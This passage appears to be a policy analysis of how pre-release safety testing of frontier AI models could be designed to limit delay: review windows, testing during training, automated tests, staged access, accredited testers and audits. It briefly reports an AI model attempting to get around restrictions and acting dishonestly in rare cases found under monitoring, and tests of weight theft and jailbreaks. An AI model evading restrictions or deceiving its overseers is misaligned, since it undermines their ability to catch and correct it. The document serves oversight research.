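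OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) supports compulsory evaluation by CAISI for the most capable models, once CAISI has enough staff and expertise. Congress would set a time limit for the evaluation, and if CAISI missed it because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could go ahead. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

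It is reasonable that a company shouldn't lose weeks of sales because Congress gave the testers too little money. But OpenAI's plan puts the whole burden of understaffing on the public, who shouldn't have to use an untested model for that reason either. The plan also gives a developer with a troubling model a reason to hope that CAISI runs late, because the company would have to publish bad findings and explain itself after a finished evaluation but might have little to publish after an unfinished one.

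*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to test their models. Suppose CAISI could finish eight full tests a year and developers submitted 20 models. The other 12 would be released with a partial test or none, though the wording of the law would be the same as if CAISI had tested all 20.

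Extra funding would help more than a different deadline. Congressional Research Service analysts note that Trump's June order relies on existing funds. A draft bill in the House would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, nearly seven times its current budget, and let it collect fees. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes outside audits and a safety report that the developer must publish by the day of release. Neither requires a waiting period, so the draft would pay for more testers without requiring developers to wait for them.

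The FRONTIER Act limits how long the government can hold a model back, not how long it can test one. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it. These limits wouldn't have shortened the suspension of Fable 5, which lasted less than three weeks. They would matter in a longer dispute, because the government would have to justify the suspension again to extend it.

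Anthropic (2026) takes nearly the opposite view from OpenAI on unfinished testing. Its *Advanced AI Framework* would require developers to engage independent evaluators regularly and would make it a violation to give them too little time or access. One possible remedy is a ban on further releases until the developer corrects the problem. A company that rushed its evaluators would then risk its next launch, while it would risk very little under OpenAI's plan.

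The drawback is that nobody can know in advance how much time is "sufficient". Anthropic suggests some protections against an overreaching agency, such as requiring it to go to court for any remedy and letting emergency measures lapse after a set period if a court doesn't uphold them. These would limit how long a mistaken ban lasts, but a developer planning a launch would still want to know the maximum number of days a review could take.

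### A six-week test in a 30-day window

Suppose a thorough test takes six weeks, or 30 working days. The steps below have to happen one after another, and the other tests run alongside them. The durations are invented.

| Step | Working days | Finished by the end of day |
|---|---|---|
| Access and set-up | 3 | 3 |
| First attack on the safeguards | 10 | 13 |
| Developer repairs the weaknesses | 5 | 18 |
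| Second attack, on the repaired version | 7 | 25 |
| Analysis and report | 5 | 30 |

A window of 30 calendar days that opens on a Monday contains 22 working days. It closes four days into the second attack, before the testers have written a report. They could plan to skip the second attack to leave time for the report. They could then describe the weaknesses they had found, but not whether the repairs worked, which is what a customer or an official would most want to know.

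Testers could also shorten every test a little, but this would weaken the search for rare jailbreaks far more than it would weaken a question set. A fixed window therefore pushes testers toward quick methods, whether or not those methods measure the danger they are worried about.

Now suppose the developer hands over the model on time but takes five extra days to supply a working version without safeguards. Set-up ends on day 8 and the first attack ends on day 18. The window closes before the repairs are finished, so the second attack never starts. The developer still launches on schedule and avoids a week of testing that a competitor would have faced if it had supplied everything on the first day.

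This needn't be deliberate, but a rule that rewards late access will get more of it.

Starting the clock only when the testers have everything they need would remove the reward for giving them access late, since five days of late access would delay the launch by five days. But it would also let the testers delay a release indefinitely by always asking for something else. The FCC's rule for cell towers handles this problem fairly well. The local government has 30 days to send a written list of everything missing from an application, and sending the list stops the clock. The clock restarts when the company responds. The government then has ten days to object that items on the list are still missing, but it can't add new ones.

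For an AI test the periods would have to be much shorter, perhaps two days for the first list and one for the reply. The testers would also need a way to ask about problems that emerge only during testing. A single extension of up to two weeks, with written reasons, would let them finish the six-week test in this example. The developer would lose at most 44 days, as long as it supplied what the testers asked for.

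Most reviews would end without the extension if testers used it as rarely as the antitrust agencies use second requests. But under the merger rules, a short first period can lead to a very long second one. So a cap on the extension matters more to a developer than whether the first period lasts 21 days or 30.

### When a release can't be undone

Approval by default is easier to defend for a hosted model than for published weights, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The difference can be large enough to change the answer. Take the six-week test again, with 12 calendar days of work left when the window closes. Assume that:

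- each day of delay costs $9.3 million, in line with $65 million a week;
- there is a 2 percent chance that the remaining tests would find a serious flaw;
- the flaw would cause $100 million of damage a day until somebody fixed it.

The last two figures are invented. Waiting costs 12 × $9.3 million, or about $112 million. If the developer releases a hosted model and the testers carry on, the expected damage is

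0.02 × 12 × $100 million = $24 million,

so it is better to release. With published weights, the damage doesn't stop when the testers finish. If it lasts a year, the expected damage is

0.02 × 365 × $100 million = $730 million,

and it is better to wait. For the hosted model, waiting becomes the better choice only if the chance of a serious flaw is above about 9 percent.

A law could therefore let developers release hosted models when the window closes, even if testing is unfinished. It could still require a completed test before a developer publishes weights, unless people can already download an equally capable model. The case for waiting is stronger for a hosted model that could help cause a single enormous attack, because 12 days would be enough time for the attack and switching the model off afterwards wouldn't repair the damage.

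The calculation also assumes that somebody keeps testing after the window closes and can act on what they find. Warner's bill and OpenAI's blueprint would leave that to the developer. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders and the review agency that Rasser proposes would fill the gap.

Without such powers, officials may use laws poorly suited to the purpose. The government suspended Fable 5 on the basis that export rules cover a foreigner's use of a model that stays on American servers, but Rasser describes that legal question as unsettled. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority. A maximum review window wouldn't prevent such a dispute unless Congress also limited what officials may do after the window closes.

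## Which ways of testing delay release least?

Testing a model during training delays release least, because work that ends before the model is finished can't postpone the release. A deadline limits delay by cutting a test short. Other designs move the work, avoid repeating it or share it among more people, though most also make the result less certain.

### Testing during training

Developers save intermediate copies of a model, called checkpoints or snapshots, and can give one to outside testers weeks before the final version exists. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* gives dates for several such tests. SecureBio, which tests models on biology, worked on two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, finishing two weeks before OpenAI released the model on 23 April. But UK AISI got its snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 only a week before the launch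 in September 2025.

The main weakness is that further training can make the final model more capable. UK AISI's work on Anthropic's Mythos Preview gives an idea of how much. The institute has two "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to take over. It reported on one version in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and on a newer checkpoint in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

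| Range | First version | Newer checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower, an attack on industrial systems | Never completed | 3 of 10 attempts |

With only ten attempts, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 3 against 6 more than a third of the time if the two versions were equally good. But no model had completed Cooling Tower before, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Anthropic also gave its partners the newer checkpoint, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, so the first results understated what those partners could soon do.

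New tools and more computing power can have a similar effect without any training. UK AISI normally limits how much text a model may process on each task in its set of shorter hacking problems. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest of these tasks on every attempt under the limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt when UK AISI removed the limit. Tools also help some models more than others. When Anthropic let its models keep notes while playing a card game, Fable 5's performance improved three times as much as Opus 4.8's.

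Forecasting may reduce this problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes a method by Snell and colleagues that uses small models to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing will have an ability. It also warns that individual abilities can appear suddenly, even when a model's overall error falls predictably, and that some training runs differ substantially from others.

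Anthropic ran some of its most important tests of Mythos 5, the expert red-teaming and uplift trials on chemical and biological weapons, on an earlier snapshot of the model (*System Card*, 2026). It expected the final model to have broadly similar abilities but didn't compare the two directly. It ran its automated tests for novel weapons on the final version, which was sensible because Anthropic found it much harder than with previous models to judge whether this one had crossed its threshold for novel weapons.

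Early versions can also look worse than the finished product. Anthropic's staff saw a few dozen significant incidents while using Mythos Preview internally, nearly all with earlier versions, and the company changed its training in response. Finding a fault at that stage gives the developer time to fix it before launch.

### Retesting only what changed

Makers of medical devices that contain AI can agree on future changes with the FDA in advance. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the company describes the changes it plans, how it will develop and test them, and what effects it expects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the company can then make the listed changes without applying again. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains that each significant change would otherwise require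 separate authorization.

This avoids a review each time, but it works only for changes that a company can describe beforehand. A device maker might plan to retrain its program on images from a second brand of scanner. An AI developer could list a cheaper version of a model or a retuned safety filter. It couldn't say what another round of general training would do, and such training is the change most likely to create a new danger.

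The EU's code of practice instead bases its exemption on results, so a model doesn't need outside evaluation if it is similar to one already judged safe. The comparison also covers characteristics such as the model's architecture, according to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and developers usually know these only for their own models. An established company can therefore compare a new model with its last one, but a newcomer has nothing to compare its first model with. Developers also have lighter publication duties for similarly safe models, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

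Anthropic regularly publishes a risk report on all its models. Under its own rule, it must analyse a new model's risks only if that model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already covered, and the company decides what counts as significant. Regulators would struggle to do better at present because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out, nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new assessment.

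A rule could require a short set of standard tests on every version and a repeat of the full assessment if a score rises by a fixed amount. Suppose a model completes a cyber range in 30 percent of attempts, and a later version must be fully retested if it reaches 50 percent. With ten attempts, a version that hadn't improved would reach five successes about 15 percent of the time and face a needless retest. With 40 attempts, this would happen less than 1 percent of the time. The extra attempts can run in parallel, so they require more computing power rather than more days.

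Such a rule would have flagged the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint, unlike a rule that applied only to new models. But a rule based on hacking scores wouldn't have flagged GPT-6.1 Astra, so the standard tests would have to cover behavior too.

### Standing access and automated tests

Testers can also save time by preparing before a new model arrives. With standing access, the contract, security controls and test environments are already in place. UK AISI, for example, has used one of its cyber ranges, The Last Ones, to test models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that common standards would leave less to negotiate each time, and that companies should appoint one person to deal with testers. Preparing in this way probably saves a few days for testers who already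 know the company, and more for those who don't.

Secure enclaves aren't ready for full use. They are protected hardware in which testers can examine a model without being able to copy it and without the developer seeing their questions. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried such a system, but only on small models outside normal service, according to Brundage and colleagues. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

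Testers also have to replace ready-made tests as models improve. Once a Mythos checkpoint had completed both ranges, UK AISI needed harder ones.

Automated testing is faster still. In February 2026, Anthropic delayed general staff use of an early version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours while a small group ran about a dozen sets of checks at once. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the checks included simulated conversations, attempts to get the model to steal its own weights, and a replay of a week of real coding requests. The group found no sign of a coherent hidden goal and recommended going ahead.

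The review missed the most worrying behavior, which emerged only when staff later used the model under monitoring. Anthropic says this happened because the automated tester couldn't convincingly imitate very long working sessions, the worst behavior was rare, and a 24-hour limit encouraged people to look for blatant failures. It also says that keeping the model within a small group meant it was used for fewer kinds of work.

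Rarity can be overcome with enough computing. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each sample, the chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's responses. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing something that rare, testers need at least 30,000 samples. Clear dishonesty appeared in fewer than 1 in 500,000 responses, so testers would need about 1.5 million samples to have the same chance of seeing it. Automated tests can produce that many samples, but the samples help only if the test resembles real work, which was harder to achieve here. Anthropic still thought the review was worthwhile and plans to repeat it. These results support using automated tests as a first filter, but not as a replacement for slower tests.

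### Staged access

Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview is the best-known example of staged access. On 7 April 2026 the company announced that it would not release the model to the public, because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It instead offered the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026).

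| Date in 2026 | Who got access |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff |
| 7 April | About 50 outside organisations (some had been using the model for several weeks) |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, once they met security requirements |
| 9 June | The public, to Fable 5, a newer model of the same class with safeguards |
| 6 October | Security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access |

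The public waited nine weeks longer than the partners for a model of this class. Most of that delay came from the need for new safeguards, not from testing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that general release required safeguards that, as far as the company knew, no developer had yet built.

Staged access mostly changes who bears a delay. A bank and a small hospital wait equally long if a developer holds a model back from everyone until testing ends. If the developer gives the model to the bank immediately, only the hospital waits, and it may wait longer than before because a developer with a partner program is under less pressure to finish preparing the public version.

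How much this helps depends on who gets in. Let W be the public's wait and v the partners' share of the total value of early access. The average delay, weighted by value, is then

(1 − v) × W

By June about 200 organisations had access or had been offered it, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands would need such tools. If every organisation benefited equally, v would be 0.2 percent or less, and staged access would barely reduce the average delay. But when Apple repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update is protected from it too. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people, and by early June the first group had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. For computer security, v could therefore be large even with few partners, though it stays close to zero for programmers who just want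 a better assistant.

The public release in June again changed who faced the delay, ending it for most users but not for people in certain fields. Anthropic made Fable's safeguards broad so that it could release the model sooner. When a request touches on hacking, biology or chemistry, the older Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. That happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, so most people got the new model's full abilities. But a biologist got very little from it, and so did the hospital's security staff if they wanted to search for flaws in their own network.

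A mandate could likewise let vetted users start while testing continues. The selection would have to be fair, because early access gives a company an advantage over competitors without it. Some restrictions could also last much longer than any test. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a later model in the series, it still limited access to a small set of vetted organisations.

### More testers and shared results

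Hiring private testers would shorten the wait for a test to begin, but wouldn't make the test itself faster. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting these testers at several levels, with endorsements for particular fields. An oversight body could withdraw accreditation. If CAISI could fully test only eight of 20 new models a year, three accredited firms could cover the other 12 by testing four each.

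METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio already do such work, but there are too few testers to support a mandate. Singer and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem even for its disclosure law.

A company might choose the most lenient testing firm, especially if it also paid the bill. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between testing firms and AI companies. A regulator could also choose the tester and collect the fee. Some government cyber tests are classified, so most private firms couldn't run them.

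Mutual recognition would mean that CAISI and UK AISI accepted each other's results. They have already jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. But neither country currently requires a test before release, so there is no legal requirement that a foreign result could satisfy. If both countries required a five-week test and the institutes worked one after the other, recognition would cut the delay from ten weeks to five. If they worked at the same time, recognition would not shorten the delay for that model, but it would free one team to start on the next.

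Recognition would also remove a second opinion. Suppose each institute has a 20 percent chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it only 4 percent of the time, but with recognition the chance goes back to 20 percent. For example, UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief first round of testing, as Anthropic acknowledged at launch, although outsiders competing for rewards had found none. Joint testing by a mixed team would keep some of the benefit of a second opinion.

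The two countries would also have to agree on what to test. Trump's June order covers only hacking, so Britain might learn nothing about biological weapons from an American result.

### Auditing the developer

An audit examines the company rather than a single model. Auditors look at how the company tests and secures its models, how it uses them internally and who can stop a release. Brundage and colleagues want slow-changing matters such as governance assessed in depth once or twice a year, and things that change daily monitored automatically. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and take from several weeks to a few months. A more thorough audit, which they recommend for the leading developers, would cost at least $1 million and take months.

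None of that time has to delay a release, because the company can launch models while the auditors work. An audit can also cover earlier stages of development, such as the stage when the Hugging Face break-in happened.

But an audit completed in March provides little evidence about a model trained in June. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, so they would add a review whenever a company releases a model or has a serious incident. Their proposal would therefore keep release reviews, but could make them shorter. An auditor who already knew that a company's tests were sound could just confirm that it had run them on the new model and followed its own rules. If that review came after the launch, it would add no delay, but people would already be using the model when the auditor found any problem.

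Another weakness of voluntary audits is the control they can give companies. The companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could withdraw at any point and remove non-public information from the published version. METR marked a removal only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. A law could prevent companies from withdrawing, but it would still have to protect their secrets.

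### One release, two schedules

Suppose a developer finishes a model on Monday 1 March and would like to release it on 15 March. (All durations here are invented, and only weekends are days off.)

In the first schedule, all testing starts after training and takes 25 working days, including repairs and the report. Testing ends on Friday 2 April and the developer releases the model on Monday 5 April, three weeks late.

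In the second, testers with standing access receive a checkpoint on 1 February. After one day of set-up they run the agent tasks and behavior tests, while a separate team spends ten days attacking the safeguards. The developer then has five days to repair what they found. All this is over by 22 February. On 1 March the testers receive the finished model and give it a short final check:

- one day of set-up;
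- five days to attack the repaired safeguards and repeat a sample of the other tests;
- two days for the report.

Fifty vetted security teams can use the model from 1 March. The check ends on 10 March, so the release goes ahead on 15 March as planned.

If the final check shows that the model became much better at hacking in its last weeks of training, the early results no longer apply. The testers then need another 19 days for tests and repairs and three for a report. They finish on 7 April, and the public gets the model on 8 April.

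| | All tests after training | Early tests and staged access | The same, but the final check finds a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted teams get the model | 5 April | 1 March | 1 March |
| Public release | 5 April | 15 March | 8 April |
| Added delay for the public | 21 days | None | 24 days |

If one model in five made such a jump, the second schedule would add 0.2 × 24 = 4.8 days on average. It would still be faster unless more than seven models in eight made a jump.

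Early testing accounts for all the time saved when nothing goes wrong. Staged access matters most when the model turns out to be more dangerous than its early tests suggested, because vetted teams then have it 38 days before everyone else. The developer would need to be able to cut off those teams' access, since they would already be using the more dangerous model.

The second schedule needs more testers. Even if nothing goes wrong, the final check might add about a quarter to the total testing, not counting set-up and reports. On its current budget, CAISI would find it hard to provide the extra testing for every model.

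### The designs compared

The savings below assume that a developer would otherwise face a five-week test after training.

| Design | Example | Time saved | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing during training | SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 | Up to several weeks | Knowledge of the final version, which may be more capable |
| Retesting only what changed | FDA change plans, the EU code | Most of a review for each small update | Detection of unexpected changes |
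| Standing access and ready-made tests | UK AISI's cyber ranges | Probably a few days, more for new testers | Difficulty of the tests, unless someone keeps renewing them |
| Automated testing | Anthropic's 24-hour review | Days or weeks | Detection of faults that appear in long, realistic work |
| Staged access | Mythos Preview | The whole wait for chosen users, none for the rest | Equal access, and protection if a partner misuses the model |
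| Accredited private testers | METR and Apollo Research, though without formal accreditation | Time in the queue | Independence, if developers choose and pay the tester |
| Mutual recognition | None yet between CAISI and UK AISI | Up to five weeks if two countries would test in turn | The chance that a second team finds what the first missed |
| Periodic audits | METR's risk report, on a voluntary basis | Most of the wait, if only a short release check remains | Knowledge of each new model |
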